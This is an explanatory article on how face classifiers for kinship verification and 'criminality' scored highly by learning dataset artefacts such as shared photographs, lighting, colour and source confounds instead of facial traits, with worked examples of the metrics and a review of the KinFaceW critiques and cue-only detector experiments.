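# Kinship and criminality classifiers that learned the dataset instead of the face

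## How a face classifier can score well without reading the face

Kinship verification means deciding from two face images whether the people in them are close relatives. A criminality classifier labels a face image "criminal" or "non-criminal". Since 2010, computer-vision researchers have published datasets and systems for both tasks, some with accuracies above 95 per cent. Critics say many of these scores may reflect how the researchers gathered their photographs. In one widely used kinship dataset, both relatives in a pair came from a single family picture. In the criminality study with the highest score, 97 per cent, the "criminal" images were mugshots, while the "non-criminal" images came from research collections. Researchers in such studies assigned the labels themselves, and the labels do not establish that anyone committed a crime.

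### Training and scoring

To build a two-class image classifier, a researcher takes a collection of labeled images and divides it at random into a training set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels on the training images as often as possible. Older systems first reduce each image to a list of hand-designed measurements, such as counts of edges running in each direction, and fit a boundary between the two classes. A neural network derives its own measurements from the pixels. Both kinds of system give each new image a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which the system classifies the image as "criminal".

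The reported result comes from the test set, which plays no part in training. Many researchers also hold back a validation set for choosing settings. In *From Same Photo*, Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) used 70 per cent of their images for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. When images are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the images into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the five results.

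Suppose a test set holds 100 faces labelled "criminal" and 100 labelled "non-criminal", and the classifier flags 90 of the first group and 20 of the second.

- Accuracy is the share of all images that receive the right label: (90 + 80) / 200, or 85 per cent.
- A miss is a "criminal" face that the classifier lets through: 10 in 100, a miss rate of 10 per cent.
- A false alarm is a "non-criminal" face that it flags: 20 in 100, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent.
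- The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the two rates coincide: if a stricter threshold gave 14 misses and 14 false alarms, it would be 14 per cent.
- The ROC curve plots the share of "criminals" caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a random "criminal" face scores higher than a random "non-criminal" one: if two "criminals" score 0.9 and 0.4 and two "non-criminals" 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

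Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Its accuracy is 50 per cent with two classes of equal size, and one in twelve with twelve. When the classes are unequal in size, a useless program can have high accuracy. For example, if 95 of 100 test faces are "non-criminal", a program that always answers "non-criminal" is 95 per cent accurate. The network that Dawson and colleagues built to detect whether two faces came from the same photograph had a strong result, with an AUC of 0.9809 and an equal error rate of 6.97 per cent.

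### Black hats and white hats

None of these measures depends on how the classifier reached its answers. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately trivial example in which everyone in the "criminal" photographs wears a black hat and everyone in the "non-criminal" photographs wears a white one. A classifier that responds only to hat colour would be 100 per cent accurate on these photographs but useless for detecting criminals.

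Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the researcher drew the test set at random from the same collection, so its "criminals" wear black hats too. The hat is an artefact, a feature that comes from how someone took, collected or processed the images rather than from the trait under study. It is also a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in this dataset but isn't what the classifier is supposed to detect.

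In a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the frame, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

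The argument is easy to put in symbols. Treat each photograph as a pair (*F*, *A*), where *F* is the content of the face and *A* the artefact, and let *Y* be the label. Write acc(*F*, *A*) for the highest accuracy that any rule using both can reach on photographs from the collection, and acc(*F*) and acc(*A*) for the highest accuracy of rules that use only one of them. A rule can always ignore part of its input, so

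acc(*F*, *A*) ≥ max{acc(*F*), acc(*A*)}.

With the hats, acc(*A*) is 100 per cent, so acc(*F*, *A*) is also 100 per cent, even if acc(*F*) is 50 per cent and the face carries no information. A high held-out score shows that *F* and *A* together predict *Y*, but not that *F* does so alone. Finding a strong artefact in a dataset also does not prove that the faces are uninformative, only that the score is no evidence either way.

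The most common problem of this kind is a source confound, in which images with different labels come from different sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines an example from text, where the cues are easier to inspect. A popular corpus for training fake-news detectors takes its 21,417 genuine articles from one newswire and its 23,481 fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that received only each article's subject tag separated the two classes perfectly. Verma then deleted the tags, the newswire's name and thousands of duplicate articles, but the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. House style ran through the whole text, so deleting a few cues did not remove it. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same classifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, little better than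 guessing. Those claims are much shorter than news articles, which may account for part of the drop, but classifiers that could really judge truth should have scored higher.

Held-out testing does catch overfitting, which is a different fault. An overfitted classifier relies on accidents of particular training images, such as a scratch on one man's photograph. No test image has that scratch, so accuracy is much lower on the test set than on the training set, and five-fold cross-validation shows this gap in each fold. A shortcut, such as hats that appear mostly in one class, produces no such gap because every fold contains it. Another ten thousand photographs collected in the same way would contain the hats as well.

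### Naming the dataset

Ordinary collections of photographs differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart at well above chance, even without an obvious cue such as a coloured hat. Torralba and Efros (2011) showed this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of twelve datasets used for object and scene recognition, and trained a simple linear classifier to say which dataset an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier should have done little better than chance, which was 8 per cent. On new images the best version was right 39 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

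Part of this was unsurprising, since some datasets had more street scenes and others more single objects. So the two researchers repeated the experiment using only cars, cropped from five of the datasets. The classifier still identified the source dataset 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Side views were especially common in one dataset, and racing cars in another. The researchers also measured how much such differences reduced performance on other datasets. Classifiers trained on one dataset to find images containing cars had a mean average precision (a measure of how well a program ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 53.4 per cent on that dataset and 27.5 per cent on the others.

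The paper became the usual reference for this worry, but a version specific to faces is older. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) cut a small patch containing no face or hair from the edge of each photograph in several face-recognition datasets, then trained a classifier to identify the person from the patch. It was right 94 per cent of the time in a dataset of ten people whose patches showed only blank background (chance: 10 per cent), and 13.5 per cent of the time in a dataset of 994 people (chance: about 0.1 per cent). Some results are weaker evidence than others, because one dataset had intentionally given each person a different background and the patches in another usually included some clothing. The result for blank backgrounds is more troubling because a person would see nothing in them to identify anyone.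 Cropping tightly to the face may not solve the problem, since lighting, focus and camera noise affect the pixels of the face as much as those of the background.

By the 2020s image datasets had become thousands of times larger, and their builders had tried hard to make them varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the earlier test of whether a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from. They used six of the newer datasets, mostly collected from the web, with a million training images from each. A modern neural network distinguished three of them (YFCC, CC and DataComp) with 84.7 per cent accuracy on held-out images, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. With all six it reached 69.2 per cent, compared with 16.7 by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the three-way task averaged 45.4 per cent, despite having unlimited time to browse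 labelled examples. Inspecting a dataset by eye is evidently a poor way to find out whether it contains a shortcut.

The same study shows how a shortcut differs from overfitting. Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from a single dataset, so the sets had no systematic differences, and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough images, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data by memorising it, but scored only about 33 per cent, which is chance, on held-out images. When trained to tell the real datasets apart, networks had high held-out accuracy, which generally improved as the researchers added training images.

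Researchers disagree about what the networks pick up. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) retrained the classifier on stripped-down versions of the images from the same three datasets. Its accuracy was 82.0 per cent with intact images, 73.2 with object outlines alone, 63.8 with a one-sentence caption in place of each image, and 48.5 with a single average colour. They concluded that the datasets differ substantially in what they depict.

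Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think the main cause is instead resolution. Their own networks scored 84 to 87 per cent on the three datasets and 68 to 70 per cent on five, where chance is 20 per cent. The original images came in different typical sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces in the pixels. When given meaningless computer-generated textures, 100 pixels square, the trained networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of them to DataComp, the dataset in which that size is common. Networks trained only on the difference between an image and a resized copy of it scored 88 to 89 per cent, better than networks trained on the images themselves.

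The textures show that resolution influences the networks' predictions. They are cleaner evidence than the residue, which probably retains some edges of the objects in the picture. But a caption can hardly carry traces of resizing, and Zeng and colleagues scored far above chance using captions alone. It seems most likely that the images contain cues from both resolution and content, and that either would be enough for a respectable score.

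For face studies, the most important point is that resizing can itself preserve a mark of the source. Researchers commonly crop photographs to the face, convert them to greyscale and bring them to one size, and may then regard the two classes as comparable. Greyscale conversion is not much of a safeguard either, since Zeng and colleagues still got 79.2 per cent from greyscale images that kept only the fine detail.

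### Three questions for every case

A high held-out score is therefore not enough to show that a program can read a trait from a face. First, the label has to be meaningful. Whether two people are mother and daughter is a fact that doesn't vary by year or country. A mugshot in the United States, however, records an arrest, and the person arrested may not have committed a crime. Bowyer and colleagues also ask how to label a photograph of someone who will later commit a crime but has not yet thought of it.

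With the artefacts removed, acc(*F*) would be above chance only if the face carried some signal about the trait. It does for kinship, because relatives resemble each other, but no sound evidence shows that it does for criminality.

A kinship classifier can learn to match the lighting of two face crops instead of the faces themselves if the lighting is easier to match. It can then score well without using family resemblance, even though that resemblance is real.

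## The KinFaceW datasets: relatives cropped from one photograph

Researchers have tested kinship verification most often on KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II ("Kinship Face in the Wild"), which were also the first kinship datasets criticized for using relatives cropped from the same picture. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2014) introduced both datasets in *Neighborhood Repulsed Metric Learning for Kinship Verification*. They searched the web for pictures of public figures and the figures' parents or children, with no limits on pose, lighting, background, age or ethnicity. Each related pair is one parent and one child.

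| | KinFaceW-I | KinFaceW-II |
|---|---|---|
| Father and son | 156 | 250 |
| Father and daughter | 134 | 250 |
| Mother and son | 116 | 250 |
| Mother and daughter | 127 | 250 |
| All related pairs | 533 | 1,000 |
| Source of the two faces, according to the makers | different photographs | the same photograph |

### Building the unrelated pairs

A classifier also needs examples of people who are not related. Lu and colleagues created these by randomly matching each parent's image with an image of someone else's child, using every image once. This gave them as many unrelated pairs as related ones. They divided the pairs into five parts for cross-validation.

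A shuffled pair matches a father from one family's photograph with a son from another's. The two faces would come from the same photograph only if both families had posed together, which is rare. In KinFaceW-II, labeling a pair as related is therefore nearly equivalent to labeling it as cropped from one photograph.

Let *p* be the share of related pairs cropped from a single photograph, and suppose that no unrelated pair is. A program that detects shared photographs perfectly, and answers "related" whenever it finds one, will be right about every unrelated pair and about a share *p* of the related ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

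(1 + *p*) / 2.

If the makers' description is exact, *p* is 1 for KinFaceW-II, where the program scores 100 per cent, and 0 for KinFaceW-I, where it does no better than guessing.

Real programs have to infer that two crops came from the same photograph by using signs in the crops, called same-photograph cues. Dawson and colleagues list lighting, shadows, background, blur, resolution, tone, clothing, camera noise and overlap between the crops. They also list age difference. A parent and child in one picture are usually separated by roughly the age at which people have children, whereas a parent and a stranger's child from another picture may be any number of years apart.

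Lu and colleagues removed some of these cues before running their own tests. They cropped each face to 64 by 64 pixels, without hair or background, and converted it to greyscale. They then equalised the brightness values, which makes dark and bright pictures more alike. These steps removed colour and much of the difference in overall brightness, but left blur, grain, the direction of the shadows and the age gap.

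Their method turns each face into a long list of measurements, *x* for the parent and *y* for the child, and learns how heavily to weight the differences between the two lists. The distance between a parent and a child is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x* − *y*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *y*)],

where *M* is the matrix of weights. The training procedure looks for an *M* that makes this distance small for true pairs. It also tries to make the distance large between each parent and the five wrong children whose measurements are closest to those of the right one, and does the same for each child and the wrong parents. A standard classifier then labels the pair. Nothing in the procedure refers to heredity. If a father and son share the blur of one lens, extra weight on blur brings them together and pushes the wrong sons away, just as extra weight on the shape of the nose might.

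A 2012 version of the method scored 69.9 per cent on KinFaceW-I and 76.5 per cent on KinFaceW-II, according to *Kinship Verification in the Wild* (2014), the report of a competition for such systems. Lu and colleagues wrote that the second dataset was easier because faces from the same picture share the conditions in which it was taken. This removes differences in lighting and age that make relatives harder to match.

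That may be part of it, and KinFaceW-II also has nearly twice as many pairs to train on. But the same gap would appear if the method treated the shared conditions as a sign of kinship. Pairs of unrelated people cropped from one photograph would help to tell these explanations apart, but shuffling produces almost none. A method that matched lighting would accept such pairs as kin, while one that relied on family resemblance should reject them.

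The makers checked whether their methods relied on ethnicity, but they ran no similar test for shared photographs. Shuffling often pairs people of different ethnic groups, so a classifier might do well just by comparing ethnicity. To test this, they took 150 East Asian and 150 Caucasian pairs from KinFaceW-I, shuffled only within each group, and concluded that their methods did not rely mainly on race.

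Lu and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 100 pairs from each of the four relations in each dataset. On KinFaceW-I, the method did better than people who saw only cropped faces and slightly worse than people who saw whole colour images. On KinFaceW-II, it did better than people in both conditions. The researchers inferred that hair, skin colour and background "also contribute to kinship verification". The background can help someone guess that two people are related even though it isn't part of either face.

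Kinship systems of the time did less well in the competition. Its organisers collected new images of public figures and their parents or children, and the best two of four teams scored 58.4 per cent, while the weakest scored 50.7. The organisers did not report whether the relatives in their pairs came from the same pictures, so the low scores cannot be confidently attributed to the absence of shared photographs.

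### Average colour as a kinship test

Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) published their objection, *Comments on the "Kinship Face in the Wild" Data Sets*, in the same journal as the 2014 paper. They asked how well a program could judge kinship using only the average colour of each of the two images.

For this they used the Lab colour space, which describes the colour of a pixel with three numbers. *L* is lightness, *a* runs from green to red, and *b* runs from blue to yellow. Chrominance is the colour without the lightness, so in Lab it is the pair (*a*, *b*). Averaging *a* and *b* over all the pixels of an image gives two numbers, *ā* and *b̄*. The ordinary straight-line distance between the averages of two images is

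*D* = √[(*ā*₁ − *ā*₂)² + (*b̄*₁ − *b̄*₂)²].

The program outputs "related" if *D* is below a chosen threshold and "unrelated" if it is above. Suppose a father and daughter are photographed under a yellowish lamp, and their crops average (14, 22) and (13, 20). The distance between them is about 2.2. An unrelated man photographed outdoors, in bluer light, averages (8, 10), which is about 11.2 from the daughter. With a threshold of 5, the program labels the father and daughter "related" and the man and daughter "unrelated".

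The program hasn't compared their faces, since scrambling the pixels of both crops until no eyes or mouth remained would leave *D* unchanged. Even so, Bordallo Lopez and colleagues found that chrominance distance, with no training and no features designed for kinship, performed comparably to the state of the art. They released their code so that others could repeat the test. For comparison, five methods from 2015 and 2016 that Dawson and colleagues list had accuracies between 73.3 and 86.3 per cent on KinFaceW-I, and between 75.2 and 83.1 per cent on KinFaceW-II.

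The comment does not show that those methods relied on the shared photograph. Some, including the one from Lu and colleagues, discarded colour first, so they can't have used average chrominance. Three of the five also did slightly worse on KinFaceW-II than on KinFaceW-I, which is hard to explain if they were fully using a cue that is supposed to be present in every related pair in KinFaceW-II and absent from KinFaceW-I. They may have used it partly or hardly at all. Even so, a competitive score on these datasets is poor evidence that a system recognises family resemblance, because average colour can earn one.

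Bordallo Lopez and colleagues recommended that kinship researchers stop using both datasets unless they had a strong reason that took the nature of the images into account. The 2014 paper by Lu and colleagues contains a possible reason, since they intended each dataset for a different use. KinFaceW-I was for organising family albums and searching for missing children, which involve comparing pictures taken at different times. KinFaceW-II was for social media, where a program might have to work out how the people in a single picture are related.

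Finding relatives in a group photograph is a reasonable goal, but KinFaceW-II is badly suited to testing it. In a picture of a wedding party, every pair of faces comes from the same photograph, whether the people are related or not. A program that had learned to detect shared photographs would classify every pair as related. A dataset for testing this task would need unrelated pairs cropped from single photographs too.

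### Most of the pairs, or all of them

Critics differ on how many of the related pairs come from the same photographs. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues say "most" in their abstract, while Bowyer and colleagues, in their 2020 critique of criminality classifiers, wrote as if all of them did.

The makers' description indicates that most of the related pairs were cropped from shared photographs, including all 1,000 in KinFaceW-II, which make up 65 per cent of the 1,533 in the two datasets together. Later surveys keep the distinction between the datasets. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) describes the combined collection as "same + different photo". *Facial Kinship Verification*, a 2022 review that Bordallo Lopez co-wrote, lists different photographs for KinFaceW-I and shared ones for KinFaceW-II.

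However, KinFaceW-I probably also contains some pairs cropped from the same photograph. Dawson and colleagues write that KinFaceW-II has more of these pairs than KinFaceW-I does, and their trained detector of shared photographs beat chance on KinFaceW-I by a wide margin. Even separate photographs can match in lighting, tone and grain if they were taken a minute apart at the same event with the same camera.

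### What colour adds

Most early kinship systems worked in greyscale. In *On the usefulness of color for kinship verification from face images*, Wu, Boutellaa and colleagues (2016) compared greyscale with colour on two benchmark datasets. They measured texture in the colour channels as well as in brightness, and colour gave better results in all three colour spaces they tried. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the comment on KinFaceW, so the same people found that colour improves kinship verification and that average colour can imitate it.

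The more welcome explanation is that skin and eye colour run in families, and a greyscale image throws most of that information away. Eye colour can't contribute much in a crop of 64 by 64 pixels, where an iris is only a few pixels wide, but skin fills most of the image. Liu and colleagues (2016) built on this idea in *A Novel Inheritable Color Space with Application to Kinship Verification*, and reported that their colour space improved on standard ones such as RGB by a large margin on KinFaceW-I, KinFaceW-II, Cornell KinFace and UB KinFace.

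UB KinFace takes family members from different original photographs, so an improvement on that dataset would be hard to attribute to shared lighting. It would still be only modest evidence for inheritance, because Liu and colleagues compared one colour space with another, which doesn't measure how much colour adds to greyscale.

Dawson and colleagues offer the less welcome explanation. They accept that skin colour might help, but point out that a colour image also carries more information about the background and the overall distribution of colour in the photograph. Tight cropping removes most of the background without removing the light that fell on the face. Roughly speaking, the colour that a camera records at a point on the skin is

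*c* = *r* × *l*,

where *r* is the share of light the skin reflects and *l* is the light arriving there, with a separate value of each for red, green and blue. Relatives tend to have similar *r*, and if they are standing in the same photograph they usually have similar *l* as well. People in a shuffled pair differ in *l* and often in *r*. On KinFaceW-II a classifier can therefore gain from colour through either quantity, and its accuracy gives no indication of which one it used.

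Even a gain that came entirely from *r* could partly reflect ethnicity rather than kinship. Skin colour varies between ethnic groups as well as between families, and a shuffled pair may combine two groups. A classifier that rejects such a pair is using a real difference between the two people, but that difference would be little help in telling a man's son from his neighbour's son if both families belong to the same group.

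The same doubt applies to the chrominance baseline, which Bordallo Lopez and colleagues described as using only the nature of the image pairs and no information about kin. The average colour of a face crop is mostly the colour of skin under some light, so part of the baseline's success may come from inherited skin colour or ethnicity rather than the shared photograph. The recommendation to abandon the datasets still holds, because a program that ignores every facial feature was competitive.

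Skin and lighting most likely both contribute, and lighting probably matters more in KinFaceW-II than in KinFaceW-I. Measuring how much each contributes would require unrelated pairs matched for ethnicity, some cropped from one photograph and some from two. Later work on colour still used the existing collections. In *Kinship Verification using Color Features and Extreme Learning Machine*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2018) tested colour features on KinFaceW-I, KinFaceW-II and TSKinFace, a dataset of parents and children also taken from family photographs. They reported results that compared favourably with those of some deep-learning methods. Their co-authors included Boutellaa and Hadid, who had recommended two years earlier that researchers stop using KinFaceW.

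## A detector of shared photographs tested on five kinship datasets

The average colour of a face crop depends on inherited skin colour as well as on the light, so a program that compares average colours may be detecting some real kinship. To measure the effect of the shared photograph more cleanly, Dawson and colleagues trained a neural network to decide whether two faces came from the same photograph, using pictures of people who were probably unrelated. They then scored its answers as if they were answers about kinship. Such a program is called a cue-only baseline because it can use only the suspected shortcut, and its accuracy measures how well the shortcut works alone.

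### Training on strangers

The researchers wrote 125 search terms for groups of people who are unlikely to be relatives, such as "school students", "business meeting" and "sport team photos". An image search returned 81,784 addresses, from which they downloaded 76,450 pictures. They ran a face-finding program on these and kept every picture with at least two faces that were 50 pixels or more in both height and width. That left 24,827 photographs with 145,618 faces, which make 914,517 pairs of people in the same picture.

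For the opposite class, Dawson and colleagues replaced one face in each pair with a random face from another photograph. The replacement always came from the same part of the data (training, validation or test), so no face appeared in more than one part. This gave them 1,321,440 pairs for training, 184,358 for validation and 323,236 for testing, half of them from shared photographs. A few labels were wrong, because some pictures were collages of separate photographs, some showed a person beside a portrait, and some probably included relatives. The researchers judged these cases too rare to matter.

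The detector starts with two identical copies of a network already trained to recognise faces. Each copy turns one face into a list of 4,096 numbers. Dawson and colleagues froze these copies, so further training could not change them, and added new layers on top. The new layers shorten the two lists, join them and convert the result into a probability that both faces came from the same photograph. At test time, the detector scores ten slightly different crops and mirror images of each pair and averages the scores.

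The resulting AUC of 98.09 per cent and equal error rate of 6.97 per cent are a little surprising, because a network for recognising people should ignore lighting and blur, which vary between pictures of the same person. Evidently its 4,096 numbers still contain plenty of information about the photograph, as well as information about the face, which matters for interpreting the results below.

### Turning the detector on relatives

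Dawson and colleagues tested the detector on both KinFaceW datasets and three others. Families in the Wild, by far the largest, covers 1,000 families, and the test used 99,962 pairs from a 2018 competition.

Cornell KinFace, which Fang and colleagues published in 2010, was the first public kinship dataset. It pairs public figures and celebrities with a parent or child, and the version in this test had only 144 related pairs. Dawson and colleagues made unrelated pairs by swapping in a random parent or child from another pair. With so few pairs, a single random shuffle could change the result, so they averaged over five shuffles.

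Qin, Tan and Chen (2015), in *Tri-Subject Kinship Verification*, argued that someone looking for a missing child will usually have pictures of both parents and may as well use both. Their dataset, TSKinFace, has 1,015 groups of father, mother and child, 513 with sons and 502 with daughters, taken from 787 family photographs. Their research group, ParNeC, offers the whole family photographs for download as well as the small face crops. An unrelated group is a real couple with another couple's child of the same sex as their own.

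The detector accepts only two faces at a time, so Dawson and colleagues ran it on father and child, then on mother and child, and kept the higher score. This tests whether the child shares a photograph with at least one parent. Comparing father with mother would not have helped, since they are a real couple in both kinds of group.

The researchers did not train the detector further on any of these datasets, but they used the kinship labels to choose the most accurate threshold for each one by five-fold cross-validation. They also tried three crop sizes and reported the best for each dataset. Both choices favour the detector slightly. A single threshold can't overfit much when it is chosen on 850 or more pairs, as it was for KinFaceW, but the risk is greater with Cornell KinFace.

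The table gives accuracies in per cent. Dawson and colleagues compiled the published results up to 2018 and the human scores. The fifth column shows how many of the methods they list did better than the detector.

| Dataset | Detector | Published methods, mean | Published methods, best | Methods ahead of the detector | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.3 | 96.9 | 18 of 26 | 71.0 |
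| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 3 of 26 | 74.0 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 5 of 10 | 67.2 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 67.2 | 74.9 | 6 of 7 | none given |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 4 of 8 | 79.5 |

Dawson and colleagues concluded that the detector matched or beat most published kinship methods. This is narrowly true over all 77 results, 41 of which are lower than the detector's, but 23 of those 41 are on KinFaceW-II. On KinFaceW-I and Families in the Wild, most methods beat the detector.

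They also wrote that the detector consistently outperforms people, but this depends on which human scores one uses. The volunteers' scores in *Facial Kinship Verification* average 78.6 per cent on KinFaceW-I, slightly above the detector, and about 83 per cent on KinFaceW-II, well below it. On Families in the Wild, people averaged 57.5 per cent, about the same as the detector. The experimenters had asked them to skip anyone they recognised.

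### Estimating how many relatives share a photograph

The detector's accuracy allows a rough estimate of how many related pairs consist of two faces from the same photograph. Dawson and colleagues did not publish such an estimate, and the one below is only an illustration.

Let *q* be the share of related pairs that come from one photograph, and suppose, as before, that no unrelated pair does. Let *h* be the detector's hit rate, the share of same-photograph pairs it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate on other pairs. It flags a share *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f* of the related pairs, which count as correct answers about kinship, and correctly passes over a share 1 − *f* of the unrelated ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is the average of the two:

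accuracy = ½[*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f* + 1 − *f*] = [1 + *q*(*h* − *f*)] / 2.

At the equal error rate, *h* is 0.930 and *f* is 0.070. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (2 × accuracy − 1) / 0.86.

An accuracy of 90.2 per cent on KinFaceW-II then implies a *q* of about 0.93. To check this, suppose there are 1,000 related and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and 935 of the related pairs share a photograph. The detector flags about 870 of those 935 and about 5 of the other 65, and correctly leaves 930 of the unrelated pairs unflagged. That makes 1,805 correct answers out of 2,000, or 90.2 per cent. The same formula gives a *q* of about 0.62 for both KinFaceW-I and Cornell KinFace, and about 0.20 for Families in the Wild. It doesn't apply directly to TSKinFace, where the detector has two chances to link the child to a parent.

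The estimate assumes that the detector works as well on the kinship images as on its own test photographs, which is doubtful for KinFaceW, where the crops are only 64 pixels across. It also assumes that the threshold is the one at which the two error rates are equal. The tuned thresholds were probably different, but that could only mean that the true *q* is somewhat smaller than the estimate. According to the formula, the best threshold for kinship accuracy is the one that makes *h* − *f* largest, whatever *q* is, and at that threshold the difference is at least 0.86.

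KinFaceW-II can be used to test the formula, because its makers said that all its related pairs came from shared photographs. If they were right, *q* is 1 and the detector should be about 93 per cent accurate for every type of relative. It scored 94.8 per cent for mothers and daughters, 92.3 for fathers and sons, 90.3 for mothers and sons, and 84.5 for fathers and daughters. Chance could easily move a result on 500 pairs by two or three points, which is enough to explain the difference from 93 per cent for every relation except father and daughter.

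Dawson and colleagues suggested that some combinations of relatives may appear together in photographs more often than others. That could explain such differences in other datasets, but not in one where every pair shares a photograph. Perhaps the makers' description isn't exact, or the detector is responding partly to the faces. The human scores in *Facial Kinship Verification* fit the second possibility, because people also did best on mothers and daughters, followed by fathers and sons, mothers and sons, and fathers and daughters. But with only four relations, the matching order could be a coincidence, or people may also be noticing shared photographs.

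### Ancestry as a second cue

The most doubtful assumption is that the detector treats relatives in separate photographs the same as strangers in separate photographs. Dawson and colleagues wrote that it has no understanding of kinship and does not detect many other misleading cues, including age, gender and ancestry. But they did not match their training pairs for any of these. Members of a school class or sports team tend to be similar in age and often in ancestry, while a face swapped in from another photograph may belong to anyone. The network could therefore have learned that people who look alike in these respects are more likely to share a photograph.

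Similarity in age was probably a strong cue during training. The photographs have about six faces on average, and six faces make 15 pairs, but the collection has 37 pairs per photograph. Large groups must therefore supply most of the pairs (a class of 30 pupils, all about the same age, makes 435). Similarity in age would not help much with kinship, though, because parents and children are about a generation apart, and so are many of the shuffled pairs.

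Ancestry is a more serious problem, because relatives usually share it and shuffled pairs often don't. A program could exploit this by labelling two people "related" if they belong to the same racial group and "unrelated" if they don't. For *KFC*, Peng, Chang and Lai (2023) had three annotators sort the people in several kinship datasets into four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian) and kept only the related pairs in which both people belonged to the same group. Based on their counts, random shuffling would put people from different groups together in about 57 per cent of unrelated pairs in Cornell KinFace, 50 per cent in KinFaceW-I and 33 per cent in KinFaceW-II.

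If *s* is that share, the imaginary program's accuracy is (1 + *s*) / 2. It would score about 78 per cent on Cornell KinFace and 75 per cent on KinFaceW-I, close to the detector's 76.7 and 76.8. On KinFaceW-II it would score 67 per cent, while the detector scored 90.2. Even without any shared photographs, ancestry could explain most of the detector's success on the first two datasets, but not its best result.

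The detector probably uses ancestry less thoroughly than the imaginary program does. If the unrelated pairs in Families in the Wild were also random, the program would score about 66 per cent there, while the detector scored only 58.6. Even if that score came entirely from ancestry, the detector would be using little more than half of what ancestry offers. If it used the same proportion on KinFaceW-I, it would score about 64 per cent, so something else would have to explain the remaining 13 points. Shared photographs are the most likely explanation, although the dataset's makers said its pairs came from different photographs. The *q* of 0.62 for KinFaceW-I is probably too high, but the true value is unlikely to be zero.

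Families in the Wild could plausibly contain no pairs cropped from shared photographs. The detector would still reach 58.6 per cent accuracy if it flagged 24 per cent of related pairs and 7 per cent of unrelated pairs, and a moderate sensitivity to ancestry or family resemblance could produce that difference.

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Families in the Wild does not have the group-photograph problem. Dawson and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the dataset has the problem, but it gives little reason to rule the problem out.

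### What published models could have used and what they did use

Dawson and colleagues concluded that deep networks built to verify kinship are probably "primarily using this much easier to detect" signal, but their experiment does not establish this. It shows that a program could reach 90.2 per cent on KinFaceW-II mostly by detecting shared photographs, so a model with a similar score need not have learned anything about family resemblance. But another model might reach the same score by comparing noses and eyes, and the detector's accuracy cannot show which method a model used.

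On Families in the Wild, the best methods must have used something besides shared photographs. With a *q* of 0.20, even a perfect detector of shared photographs would score only 60 per cent. The best method in Dawson and colleagues' list scored 74.9, and *Facial Kinship Verification* reports a later one at 79.3. Those methods might have used family resemblance, or ancestry and age, which are also easier to learn than resemblance. On KinFaceW-II, a perfect detector would score about 97 per cent, so shared photographs could account for almost any published result.

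Comparing the two KinFaceW datasets gives some indirect evidence about what the models used. The detector's accuracy was 13.4 points higher on KinFaceW-II than on KinFaceW-I, because many more of the relatives in KinFaceW-II come from the same photograph. A kinship model that relied on the same cue should show a similar rise.

*Facial Kinship Verification* lists results on KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II for 13 methods that use hand-designed measurements and nine that use deep learning. The hand-designed methods scored between 6.3 points lower and 8.3 points higher on KinFaceW-II than on KinFaceW-I. Six of the nine deep-learning methods scored between 9.0 and 11.2 points higher, including the first deep network trained for the task, which went from 77.5 to 88.4 per cent.

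This fits the suspicion that deep networks learn to detect shared photographs more than hand-designed methods do. It isn't conclusive, because KinFaceW-II also has nearly twice as many pairs, and deep networks generally benefit more from extra training data. One of the other three deep-learning methods improved by only 0.8 points.

Yosi Keller, whose 2018 method with Shahar Mahpod scored 87.0 per cent on KinFaceW-II and 76.6 per cent on Cornell KinFace, accepted the criticism of his own work. He told Communications of the ACM that algorithms "were just learning to identify [face] crops coming from the same image", and that his own algorithm was biased, as was every other paper using the older datasets. Keller knew his system well, but the article doesn't describe any test of it.

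Dawson and colleagues report no direct test of whether any published kinship model used the shared photograph, though such a test would have been fairly easy. They had collected more than 900,000 pairs of people who shared a photograph and were mostly unrelated. They could have run a trained kinship model on these pairs and compared how often it called them relatives with how often it did so for strangers in separate photographs. A much higher rate for the pairs who shared a photograph would be good evidence that the model used the shared photograph.

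### Removing the cue or balancing it

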